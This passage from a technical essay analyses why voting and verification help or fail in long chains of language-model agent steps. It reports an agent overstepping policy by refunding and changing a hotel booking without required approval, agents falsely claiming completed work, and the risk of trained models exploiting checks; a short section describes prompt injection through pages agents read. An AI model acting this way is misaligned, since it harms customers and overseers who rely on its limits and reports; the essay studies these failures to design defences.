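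The comparison is weaker evidence against MAKER than it seems, because Pushkin and Abbé left out red-flagging. They doubted that it would catch errors a model makes with confidence. But most of the errors they found came from copying the board, and at the hardest steps the models typically dropped or added a checker in a long row of the same colour. A parser that counted the checkers, as MAKER's parser counted the disks, would have discarded all of those answers, even if many calls agreed on them.

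## Do language-model errors behave like gate noise?

At the hardest steps of the Checkers puzzle, most calls to the model made the same mistake. Most of von Neumann's gates almost never err together, because each one errs with the same small probability, regardless of its inputs, the other gates and earlier errors. Language-model errors depend on the input, other calls and earlier errors. Most of these dependencies harm an agent, but one can help.

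### Errors that cluster on particular steps

Suppose a model is right 99.9% of the time at almost every step. But at one step in 100,000, it is right only 40% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. Its average accuracy drops from 99.9% to 99.8994%, a drop no practical test would detect. A designer who tested 10,000 randomly chosen steps would have a 90% chance of sampling none of the bad ones.

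A run of a million steps would include about ten of them. The table shows how many errors to expect under first-to-ahead-by-*k* voting.

| Required lead *k* | Errors at ordinary steps | Errors at the ten bad steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1,000 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 7.7 |
| 8 | practically 0 | 9.6 |

Voting removes nearly all the errors, but the few that remain are enough to make the run fail. With a lead of three, each bad step comes out right 23% of the time, and all ten come out right in about four of every 10 million runs. A larger lead lowers both rates. The step that needed 18 votes in the million-step experiment was nearly as error-prone. Threshold theorems exclude such steps by requiring a low error rate for every operation.

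### The voting floor and the effective committee

Bad steps are one example of a common cause. To analyse common causes in general, let *S* stand for everything the voters share at a step, such as the prompt and their training data. Given *S*, each voter is right with probability *p*(*S*), independently of the others. As the number of voters grows, the share of correct votes approaches *p*(*S*), so the majority is right if *p*(*S*) is above one half and wrong if it is below. Aksu concludes that the error rate of a very large committee is

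the probability that *p*(*S*) is below ½.

This is the voting floor, and extra voters can't lower it. With more than two possible answers, plurality voting has a similar floor, the probability that some wrong answer is more likely than the right one. In the example above, the floor is one in 100,000, so an error-free run lasts about 100,000 steps on average, however many votes the controller collects. But if shared causes never push the voters' accuracy below one half, there is no floor. A large enough quantum code can survive a mild burst of errors for the same reason.

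The other standard measure is the effective committee size. Let *p* be the average accuracy of a voter and *c* the correlation between any two voters' errors. A single vote, counted as 1 if right and 0 if wrong, has variance *p*(1 − *p*), and two votes have covariance *cp*(1 − *p*). Adding up the variances and covariances of *n* votes and dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the share of correct votes:

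*p*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*c*)/*n*.

For *m* independent voters the variance would be *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*. The two are equal when

*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*c*).

When the correlation *c* between voters is positive, the effective number of independent voters, *m*, never exceeds 1/*c*. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the same limit for language models that judge other models' answers.

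The effective size measures how much the vote share fluctuates, so it can be a poor guide to accuracy. Suppose two committees have members who are right 90% of the time on average, with an error correlation of one third, which limits the effective size of each committee to three independent votes. Members of the first are always right on three quarters of the questions and right 60% of the time on the rest. If this committee is large enough, it makes almost no errors. Members of the second are right 96% of the time on most questions but only 40% of the time on the remaining 10.7%. If this committee is large, it gets that 10.7% wrong, which is slightly worse than the 10% error rate of a single member.

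### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Software engineers had the same problem with N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and a voter compares the outputs. It is meant to protect against bugs, which identical copies would share. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently.

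Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million new tests and compared the results with those of a trusted program.

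The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million tests. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 tests. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those tests eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For instance, some programs checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, and ignored the case of 180 degrees. Programs from both universities shared faults, and the students mostly agreed about which parts of the problem were hardest. People can make the same mistakes without copying each other because some parts of a problem are difficult for almost everyone.

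Voting would still have helped. By Knight and Leveson's counts, at least two programs in a randomly chosen trio failed on the same test about 37 times in a million. That is far more than the one in a million that independence predicts, but the average program failed 19 times as often on its own. Knight and Leveson said their result did not mean that N-version programming never works.

Some proponents of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence when a system must almost never fail. Designers of very long agent runs have the same difficulty, because a shared error too rare to appear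 in any practical test can still end the run.

### Repeated calls to one model

The cheapest committee consists of several calls to the same model. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers to questions were correct. They measured the dependence between voters' errors with a latent correlation. In their statistical model, each voter has a hidden score for each item and errs when the score passes a cutoff. The latent correlation is the share of the score's variance that comes from a component common to all voters. It is usually higher than the ordinary correlation between errors; for voters who are right 80% of the time, a latent correlation of 0.6 corresponds to an ordinary one of about 0.37.

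Across repeated samples from the same model at a temperature of 0.7, the median latent correlation was 1.00. A model that misjudged an item once would nearly always misjudge it again, and a majority vote over three samples barely improved the results. Between open models from different families, the latent correlation averaged about 0.6.

In this model, the voting floor for voters with accuracy *p* and latent correlation *r* is

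Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*)/√*r*),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. With *p* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.6, even an unlimited number of voters only reduces the error rate from 20% to 14%. If the same correlation held for a model that is right 99.9% of the time, the floor would be about one in 30,000, far too high for a million-step run. That last figure is only a rough guide, because it depends on the extreme tail of a normal distribution that Li and Hai fitted to much less accurate voters.

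Repeated calls can be much more independent than this. In the Hanoi puzzle, none of gpt-4.1-mini's errors on 10,000 steps recurred in a second run. The difference probably comes from the kind of error. If a model misreads a list of disks, another call will usually read the list correctly, but a common misconception that the model has learned will usually recur. Repeated calls therefore work best on steps that the model can usually do correctly.

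A misconception may not produce a close vote. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 science questions. Both had high confidence in the wrong answers they shared, though there were too few of these to draw firm conclusions.

### Committees of different models

Models from different companies also share many errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) used five models to classify software. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) had three models determine how real events had turned out. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) analysed trading signals from three models.

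| Task | Models | Correlation | Effective committee size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations between sentences | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Classifying software packages | 5 | 0.52 | 1.6 |
| Outcomes of real events | 3 | 0.53 to 0.69 | 1.3 to 1.5 |
| Trading signals | 3 | 0.96 | 1.03 |

The figures for software packages use the correlation between the models' answers, which also counts agreement on correct answers, while the other rows use correlations between errors. Some of the correlation comes from shared inputs. Kota gave all three models the same search results for each question, so a missing or misleading source affected every vote.

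In Kohli's main test, the majority vote of nine models was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. Independent voters with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. The labels came from the majority opinion of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so some answers counted as errors may be defensible. But on two further datasets, the majority vote did worse than the best single model, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

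*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, lower than the best single model's 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right.

If every model is wrong, no method that selects one of their answers can be right. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often this happens with 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 open-ended mathematics problems (5.2%), while a statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.1%. Seventeen cases are few, and a wrong answer key or a grading error would also make every model appear to fail. Still, Chen proves that correlations between pairs cannot determine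 how often a whole group fails, so a designer has to measure that directly.

More capable models may not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), whose largest dataset covers 349 models, found that more accurate models had more correlated errors. A committee of better models may therefore have less independent errors than a committee of weak ones, even though each member makes fewer errors.

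### Errors that depend on earlier errors

A gate that receives a wrong bit will probably output a wrong result, but the gate itself doesn't become less reliable. A language model can become less reliable when its input contains errors, as Sinha and colleagues demonstrated with their running-sum exercise. They gave a model a list of words, each with a number attached. At every turn, the model received one of the words and had to add its number to the previous total. The researchers rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers were wrong. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

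The models made more new errors when the history contained more errors, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. They suggest this happens because the models are trained to continue text, and more mistakes are a likely continuation of a history full of mistakes. Making the models larger did not help. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect at the hundredth turn when the history was correct, but they got worse as the researchers added errors to it.

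Reasoning models largely escaped the effect. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 had about the same accuracy at the hundredth turn even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their training may have favored success at the task over the most likely continuation. They also worked out each turn without referring to their earlier answers. For models without this kind of reasoning, deleting the history reduced the effect, while telling them to check their own work only partly corrected it. Majority voting allowed only slightly longer runs.

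Such feedback could be dangerous for an agent that tolerates some errors. Suppose its error rate is *a* with a clean history and rises by *b* times the share of earlier answers that were wrong. The share of wrong answers, *x*, then settles where *x* = *a* + *bx*, so *x* = *a*/(1 − *b*). With *a* = 1%, *x* is 2% if *b* is 0.5 and 10% if *b* is 0.9. If *b* is 1 or more, errors accumulate until nearly every answer is wrong.

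Correcting each step before the next begins prevents this feedback, because wrong answers never enter the history. Each call in MAKER received only the previous move and the current position. An agent that carries a long record of its own attempts lacks this protection unless the controller removes the wrong answers from it.

### Why correlation between steps can help

Correlated errors are harmful among voters on the same step, but they can be helpful across the steps of a chain. If two successive steps each succeed 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, both succeed 81% of the time. If they always succeed or fail together, both succeed 90% of the time, and if they never fail together, 80%. In general, for success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and correlation *c*, the chance that both succeed is

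*p*₁*p*₂ + *c*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The same formula, with error rates in place of success rates, gives the chance that two voters are both wrong. Positive correlation raises this chance as well as the chance that two steps are both right. It therefore helps a chain, which succeeds only if every step is right, but hurts a vote, which fails when its members are wrong together.

The argument extends to any number of steps. If earlier successes make the next success more likely, each step's success rate after a correct history is at least its average success rate. By the product rule, the chain's success rate is then at least the product of the steps' average success rates.

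If a model errs independently at 1% of steps, it completes a hundred steps without error 37% of the time. Now suppose it never errs on half of all tasks and errs at 2% of steps on the others. The average error rate is still 1%, but the chance of completing a hundred steps without error rises to 57%, because the errors are concentrated in fewer runs. However, repeated attempts at a hard task will tend to fail too.

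For given average error rates, positive correlation between errors at different steps raises the chance of success. Khanal, Tao and Zhou claim the opposite in *Beyond pass@1*, where they attribute to this correlation their agents' shortfall from the product rule's predictions on long tasks. An agent's persistence in an error can't explain the shortfall either, because the run has already failed at the first error.

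Their own figures suggest a different cause. The model Mistral Nemo completed 53.5% of short tasks and 12.1% of medium ones, which they treat as twice as long. If a medium task were two short ones in a row, independent errors would give a completion rate of 28.6%, and positively correlated errors would give a higher one. A rate of 12.1% would require a correlation of about −0.66, meaning that success in one half made failure in the other much more likely. It is far more plausible that the longer tasks contained harder work.

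They also report that GLM-4.5 Air failed to complete the first subtask in 1% of runs on short tasks and 25% of runs on very long ones, and they take this as a sign of correlated errors. But no earlier subtask could have confused the agent, so the first subtasks of the long tasks must have been harder for it.

### How much the remedies help

Using different models reduces shared errors compared with sampling one model repeatedly. Li and Hai's latent correlations fell from nearly 1 to about 0.6 with different models, and Chen found that a diverse group beat repeated samples of one model when the individual models were equally accurate. Choosing models from different families adds little further benefit. On one set of questions, Chen measured an average correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.46 between them. On a harder set, the averages were 0.40 and 0.38.

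Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this remedy with probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations to label statements true or false. Pairing probes from different model families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. However, the share of false statements that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second type of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Across all the pairs tested, the share ranged from 0.5% to 29%. Designers should therefore prioritize accuracy over diversity when choosing voters, because the errors a weak voter adds can outweigh the benefit of its independence.

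Giving some voters more weight than others doesn't help much either. The established methods Kohli tried closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and an independent one, even with access to the right answers. When Kota let the models discuss their answers before voting, accuracy fell from 83.4% to about 76%, partly because some models dropped correct answers after others argued confidently for wrong ones.

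Rewording the prompt had little effect in Kohli's tests. The nine models were equivalent to 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes across three prompts and two temperatures. Every model got the same prompt in each test, so giving each voter a different wording might help somewhat. Larger changes to the input can matter. For example, GPT-5.2 solved its hardest Checkers step every time when the call started two moves earlier.

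Discarding suspicious answers works well when the system can leave some questions unanswered. Kota kept only the questions on which all three models agreed with high confidence. These were 47% of the total, and the models answered 97.9% of them correctly. On the remaining questions, the vote was right only about 71% of the time. An agent can't skip the hard steps of a chain, so it needs another way to do them. Even the agreed answers were wrong about 2% of the time, which is far too often for a long chain. In Kohli's main test, unanimous votes of all nine models were wrong 9% of the time.

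MAKER's red-flagging avoids part of this difficulty by sampling the same step again, but it can remove a shared error only if the error leaves a visible sign, such as an unusually long answer.

Gorbett and colleagues describe another sign of shared errors. They ask two models about a pair of opposite statements, such as "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", exactly one of which is true. If both models accept both statements, they must share an error, and the controller can detect it without knowing the right answer. The method misses cases in which both models accept only the false statement, so its count of shared errors is a lower limit. The count can be close to zero for models with consistent misconceptions.

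The largest improvement came from examining the reasons behind the votes. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) located where several agents' arguments diverged and had another model compare the evidence for each branch. On a set of school mathematics problems, this recovered the right answer in 65% of cases where the majority was wrong and a minority was right. Overall accuracy rose by an average of about three percentage points across four benchmarks. The agents were small models, and the method can't help when none of them has found the right answer.

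### Errors that somebody causes on purpose

Agents read web pages, messages and files written by other people, some of whom may want the agents to fail. A hostile author can hide instructions in a page or try different wordings until one reliably misleads the model. The chance of an error at that step then depends on the attacker's skill and can't be estimated by measuring errors on randomly chosen steps.

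Threshold theorems don't cover an attacker who controls a page the agent reads, even when they allow for an adversary. The adversary in the quantum theorem of Aliferis and colleagues can choose what each fault does but can't force one to occur at a chosen place. The attacker may be able to do so, and a single success is enough to spoil a run of a million steps.

Voting offers little protection if every model call reads the same page and an attacker has put text on it. Once that text makes a wrong answer more likely than the right one, adding votes makes the attack more likely to succeed. Different models might resist different attacks, but an attacker who can test texts against all of them can look for one that works on most.

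Protection therefore has to come partly from limits on what a model call can do. One of Wang and colleagues' requirements for a dependable agent is that injected content must gain no authority over its actions. A controller can enforce part of this with ordinary software. For example, it can refuse any payment to an account the user has not approved, no matter how many model calls vote for it.

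## How much more can verification achieve than voting?

A controller that refuses every payment to an unapproved account is using a verifier. A verifier examines the proposed answer instead of counting the calls that gave it, so it can reject an answer that every call gave. How much this helps depends on the verifier's true-acceptance rate, *T*, which is the probability that it accepts a right answer, and its false-acceptance rate, *F*, which is the probability that it accepts a wrong one.

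### The odds rule

Suppose a model call gives the right answer with probability *p*. The answer is then right and passes the check with probability *pT*, and it is wrong and passes with probability (1 − *p*)*F*. By Bayes' theorem, an accepted answer is right with probability *pT*/(*pT* + (1 − *p*)*F*). Its odds, meaning the probability that it is right divided by the probability that it is wrong, are

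*pT*/((1 − *p*)*F*) = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *T*/*F*.

Acceptance therefore multiplies the odds by *T*/*F*, which Aksu calls the verification odds law. If several verifiers accept the same answer, their ratios multiply, provided their errors are independent once we know whether the answer is right.

A model that is right 55% of the time has odds of about 1.22 to 1 of being right. A verifier with *T* = 0.8 and *F* = 0.2 multiplies those odds by four each time it accepts the answer. Five acceptances multiply them by 1,024, which lowers the chance of error to 0.08%. A majority vote would need about 950 samples to get below 0.1%, and first-to-ahead-by-*k* voting would need a lead of 35, or about 350 calls on average.

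Verification takes more than five calls, however, because a right answer passes all five checks only 33% of the time. The controller has to generate about 5.5 answers to get one that passes. If each check counts as one model call, that makes 33 calls, or 19 if the controller stops checking an answer at its first rejection.

### When a vote is the better check

An agreeing vote is also a kind of check, and a better model makes it a stronger one, so a mediocre verifier is most useful when the model is poor. With two possible answers, another call agrees with a right answer with probability *p* and with a wrong one with probability 1 − *p*, so its agreement multiplies the odds that the answer is right by *p*/(1 − *p*). For the model above, that factor is only 1.22, and one acceptance by the verifier raises the odds about as much as seven agreeing votes. For a model that is right 99.9% of the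 time, the factor is 999, and one agreeing vote raises the odds about as much as five acceptances by the same verifier.

The threshold for verification is a ratio of *T* to *F* of one, at which acceptance carries no information. If *T* is smaller than *F*, the designer can reverse the verdicts, as with a relay that is less likely to close when the signal is on.

Unlike voting, verification can work even when the right answer isn't the model's most common one. At a step where the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time, five acceptances by the verifier above would raise the odds that the answer is right from 2 to 3 to 683 to 1, if the verifier's two rates still hold at that step. Even a model that is right 1% of the time could reach an error rate below 0.1% if each answer had to pass nine checks, but the controller would have to generate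 about 745 answers for each one it accepted.

### Retrying until the verifier accepts

With a perfect verifier, retrying until an answer passes takes the same average number of attempts per step however long the chain is. A model that is right 60% of the time needs an average of 1.67 attempts per step, each followed by a check. Voting with that model takes 210 calls per step for a million-step chain, and more for longer chains.

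An imperfect verifier lets some errors through, so longer chains need more checks. Zhao and colleagues give exact formulas for a controller that accepts an answer only if *k* independent checks all accept it. With a per-step error rate *e*, an attempt passes with probability

*s* = (1 − *e*)*T*^*k* + *eF*^*k*.

An accepted answer is wrong with probability *q* = *eF*^*k*/*s*, and a chain of *n* steps fails with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. If each check takes *c* model calls, the chain takes an expected *n*(1 + *kc*)/*s* calls. The table applies these formulas to a million-step chain with a 95% chance of success, a model that is right 60% of the time, and checks that take one call each.

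| *T* | *F* | Checks per answer | Answers generated per step | Total calls per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 12 | 24 | 315 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 8 | 3.9 | 35 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 4 | 1.7 | 8.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.7 | 3.3 |

The verifier in the first row needs more model calls than voting, because a right answer passes all twelve checks only 7% of the time. Aksu describes the overhead of verification as logarithmic, but under this rule only the number of checks per answer grows logarithmically. More checks reject more right answers, and Zhao and colleagues prove that the number of model calls per step grows as a power of the chain's length. For the first verifier, a chain a thousand times as long needs about three times as many model calls per step.

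Most of the 315 calls per step result from discarding answers too readily. With *T* = 0.8 and *F* = 0.2, a rejection divides the odds that the answer is correct by four, so it cancels one acceptance. The controller could keep checking an answer until acceptances outnumber rejections by twelve, and discard it as soon as rejections lead by one. This gives the same reliability with about 23 calls per step, and that number again grows only as the logarithm of the chain's length.

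### Verification at every level of a task

The odds rule also applies to tasks that a system splits into parts, solves and reassembles, possibly at many levels. Suppose each answer combines *m* parts, each part is wrong with probability *x*, and the combining step fails with probability *c*. The combined answer is wrong with probability at most *mx* + *c*. If a verifier then checks it, and a rejection makes the system redo that whole branch of the task, the error rate after acceptance is about

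*x*′ = (*mx* + *c*)/(*T*/*F*).

Over many levels, the error rate settles at *c*/(*T*/*F* − *m*) if *T*/*F* is larger than *m*. Otherwise errors build up from level to level. The threshold for *T*/*F* is now the number of parts, *m*, because every level collects the errors of several branches. With two parts, a 1% chance of a combining error and a *T*/*F* of four, the error rate stays near 0.5% at any depth.

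The amount of work depends mainly on the true-acceptance rate, *T*. A task split in two at each of 20 levels has about a million smallest parts. If *T* = 0.8 and *F* = 0.2, redoing rejected branches multiplies the work by about 120. If *T* = 0.99 and *F* = 0.25, the ratio of *T* to *F* is almost the same, but the work less than doubles. A verifier that often rejects good work adds a lot of work near the top of the tree, where each rejection repeats a large share of the task.

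### Blind spots

These calculations hold only if each check brings new evidence. Rerunning the same tests on the same program brings none. Asking the same model again usually brings little. Li and Hai found that a model that misjudges a claim or a solution once nearly always misjudges it again.

Suppose that 10% of wrong answers always get past the verifier with *T* = 0.8 and *F* = 0.2, and that the others pass 11% of the time, which keeps the overall false-acceptance rate at 20%. For the model that is right 55% of the time, the accepted answers then have these error rates:

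| Checks that must all accept | Independent errors | With the blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 12% |
| 3 | 1.3% | 14% |
| 5 | 0.08% | 20% |
| 10 | about 0.0001% | 43% |

After the second check, each further check lowers the share of accepted answers that are right, because it rejects some right answers but passes every wrong answer in the blind spot.

Retrying can do similar damage at hard steps. Even with an excellent verifier (*T* = 0.8, *F* = 0.01), 55% of accepted answers will be wrong at a step the model gets right only 1% of the time. If the model can't find the right answer at all, a controller that keeps retrying will eventually accept a wrong one. The controller should therefore limit the number of attempts and treat a long run of rejections as a warning.

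Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan made this argument in *Inference Scaling fLaws* (2024), which studied models that generated programs repeatedly until one passed a benchmark's tests. Weaker models wrote more wrong programs that passed the tests, so no number of retries could make them as accurate as a single attempt by a sufficiently strong model. When wrong programs carried a penalty, the best number of attempts could be below ten.

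The later formulas of Zhao and colleagues also cover checks that share blind spots. The designer replaces (1 − *e*)*T*^*k* with the measured frequency of attempts that are right and pass every check, and *eF*^*k* with the measured frequency of attempts that are wrong and pass every check. If the second frequency has to be very small, measuring it takes a large sample, as does finding the rare steps that mislead every voter.

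### Checking linked mathematics problems

Zhao and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra itself as the verifier in their test on 70 chains of 16 linked mathematics problems. They had settled their methods on 30 other chains first.

| Arrangement | All 16 answers right | Final answer right | Input tokens per chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole chain in one call | 64 of 70 | 65 of 70 | 1,311 |
| One problem per call, with full history | 65 of 70 | 67 of 70 | 35,124 |
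| One problem per call, with only the needed result and a verifier | 70 of 70 | 70 of 70 | 3,217 |

If the first and last arrangements were equally good, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. That figure overstates the evidence because the team built all 100 chains from 207 problems. Each problem must have appeared about eight times, so a few hard ones could account for all the failures. Seventy successes in a row rule out only a failure rate above about 4% per chain. The result is a good sign for checking by the same model, but the shorter prompts may have contributed to it, and it is weak evidence about chains of thousands of steps.

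### Filtering and repair

Rejecting a wrong answer doesn't supply a right one. InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* compared six ways to make a system more reliable at extracting records. Voting and self-correction withheld doubtful records but didn't recover accuracy. Deterministic checks did better than paid models, and the quality of the initial extraction limited how many good records the system could deliver.

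The odds rule explains this pattern. If the model that is right 55% of the time makes one attempt at each record, five checks let through 18% of the records, and nearly all of those are right. But the checks also reject two thirds of the right answers. Retries can recover the rejected records only if a new attempt has a reasonable chance of succeeding where the last one failed. The article recommends replacing generation with a deterministic lookup where possible, which removes the error instead of filtering it out.

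### Checking what the agent actually did

For an agent that changes records, the obvious verifier is a program that inspects those records afterwards. Microsoft's ThinkingBox does this in a simulated business, grading agents on "the records they leave behind" (Kundu, 2026, *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed*).

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, used it to run 18 models 20 times on each of 507 tasks, such as refunds, insurance claims and requests for software access. The agent talks to a simulated customer and uses the company's tools. A program then compares the final database with the correct state, and fails the agent for any wrong, missing or extra change. In 30 tasks, the program also checks the agent's final message.

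| Model | Average success | Tasks passed every time | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 31 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average, but a verifier would help Kimi-K3 much more. With a perfect verifier and up to 20 attempts per task, Kimi-K3 would have completed 476 of the 507 tasks and GPT-6 Astra 360. GPT-6 Astra gains less from extra attempts because its results are much more consistent, so it tends to fail the same tasks repeatedly.

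The experiment also shows that the ordinary signs of completion are poor evidence of success. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 models. In 67% of them, the agent had changed some record, its last tool call had returned no explicit error, and it had ended the conversation as if the work were complete. A verifier that relied on these signs would have a false-acceptance rate of 0.67, so its ratio could not exceed 1.5. About 34% of all runs succeeded, so even if this verifier accepted all of them, only 44% of the runs it accepted would be right.

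*ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) describes a task in which a traveller asks to move a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a cheaper room. Company policy requires a manager's approval first. In 15 of 20 attempts, the open model Qwen3.8-27B changed the booking anyway, refunded money and told the traveller the change was done. A vote among the attempts would have chosen the forbidden change. In another case, an agent told a traveller it had added a request for a quiet room, but the field in the booking was still empty.

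The same check can serve as a training signal. Microsoft trained Qwen3.8-27B on separate tasks and rewarded it only when the final state passed every check. Its average success rate rose from 51.7% to 60.8%, and the number of tasks it passed in all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107. It also left the hotel booking alone every time. But training selects for outputs that pass the check even more strongly than retrying does, so if the check missed some kinds of error, the model would learn to exploit them.

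ThinkingBox has two advantages that a working company lacks. First, it resets the database before every attempt. In a company, a refund has already gone out by the time a later check finds the mistake, so the check has to run on a copy of the records or before the change takes effect. Second, ThinkingBox's designers specified the correct final state of each task. A company's software can compare the records with the agent's report, which would expose the missing quiet-room request, and with fixed rules, which would expose the missing approval. But the software usually can't determine whether the agent chose the best of several permitted actions.

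### From proof checkers to model judges

Verifiers differ mainly in the evidence they use, which also determines their blind spots.

| Verifier | Evidence | Wrong answers that can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Every inference in a formal proof | Valid proofs of the wrong statement |
| State check | The records after the agent has finished | Harm outside those records, and choices that the rules allow but the customer didn't want |
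| Tests | A program's output on selected inputs | Programs that fail only on other inputs |
| Model judge | The text of an answer and what the model has learned | Misconceptions the judge shares, and text written to mislead it |

Proof checkers come closest to the perfect verifier assumed in the formulas. They apply fixed rules to each line, so a persuasive but invalid argument has practically no chance of passing. But they also reject sound arguments that nobody has written out in full formal detail.

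Tests and state checks can be equally exact about what they cover, but they cover less. Knight and Leveson's 27 programs had each passed 200 random tests, yet 21 failed at least once in the next million. Tests on new inputs add evidence, but rerunning the first 200 would have found nothing.

Model judges can assess work that no program can, but their false-acceptance rates are hard to measure. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 to check 19,390 messages from the simulated customers for important claims that the available information didn't support. The judges flagged 1,227 messages and passed 18,106. People reviewed 60 messages from each group and agreed with every pass but only about half of the flags.

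The judges seem overcautious, but the sample is too small to show how many bad messages they miss. Finding no errors among 60 passes is compatible with an error rate of up to 5%, which would mean about 900 bad messages among all the passes. The judges flagged only about 650 genuinely bad ones. Their false-acceptance rate could therefore be close to zero or above one half, and the ratio *T*/*F* could be very large or less than two. To estimate the ratio well, a designer needs a large sample of answers known to be wrong.

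### Was the specification right?

A proof checker can establish that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification describes what somebody wanted. Suppose a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a checker will correctly accept a proof that it does. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

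A wrong specification is the clearest example of a common cause, because every attempt and every check relies on it. If one specification in 50 is wrong in a way that matters, a perfect checker still leaves up to 2% of the finished work wrong. Retrying can't reduce that share and can even increase it, because when the intended program is hard to write and the specification has a loophole, the first attempt to pass is likely to use the loophole.

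Li and colleagues removed tasks with ambiguous goals before testing any model, and their simulated customers never change their minds or misremember facts. A benchmark needs such restrictions to give clear results, but real customers often don't know exactly what they want until they see it. Evidence of what they want must come from outside the formal system. For example, a designer can run the program on a few cases where the customer already knows the correct result, or look for an absurd program that would satisfy the specification.

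## Which tasks can be divided into small checkable steps?

The threshold argument applies only to tasks that meet four requirements. Many tasks lack one of these, a specification for a verifier to check against, and others fail a different requirement.

1. **A known division into steps.** Correct results for all the steps must add up to a correct result for the whole.
2. **A compact state.** Whatever a step needs from earlier work must fit in a short record that the controller can pass on exactly.
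3. **A recognisable right answer at each step.** Voting needs correct answers that match each other, and verification needs a test that separates right from wrong before the next step begins.
4. **Actions that can wait.** The controller must be able to hold back a step's effects on the outside world until a vote or a check has accepted it.

Von Neumann's machines met all four requirements by design. For agents, these requirements are a bigger obstacle than the error rate. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 runs in which agents fixed bugs in real software, carried out tasks in a computer terminal or analysed biological data, and human annotators marked the mistakes. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in the software tasks and 5.3% of the time in the terminal tasks. If those errors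 were independent across repeated calls, a lead of three or four votes would give a 95% chance of completing a thousand steps without an error. But a controller can hold such votes only if it can compare the proposed steps and delay their effects.

### Four tasks

| Task | Known division | Compact state | Recognisable right answer | Actions can wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long arithmetic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
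| Software migration | Mostly | Partly | Where good tests exist | Yes, except for live data |
| Open-ended research | No | No | For some parts | Usually |
| Negotiation by e-mail | No | Partly | No | Only until the message goes out |

Long arithmetic meets every requirement. Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers by the school method takes a million one-digit multiplications. Each step needs only the two digits being multiplied, the digit already in that column and the carry, and its result never exceeds 99. Short problems don't need to be split into steps. In *OrchestraBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved small problems of the form (a + b) × (c + d) every time, whether it worked in one step or three.

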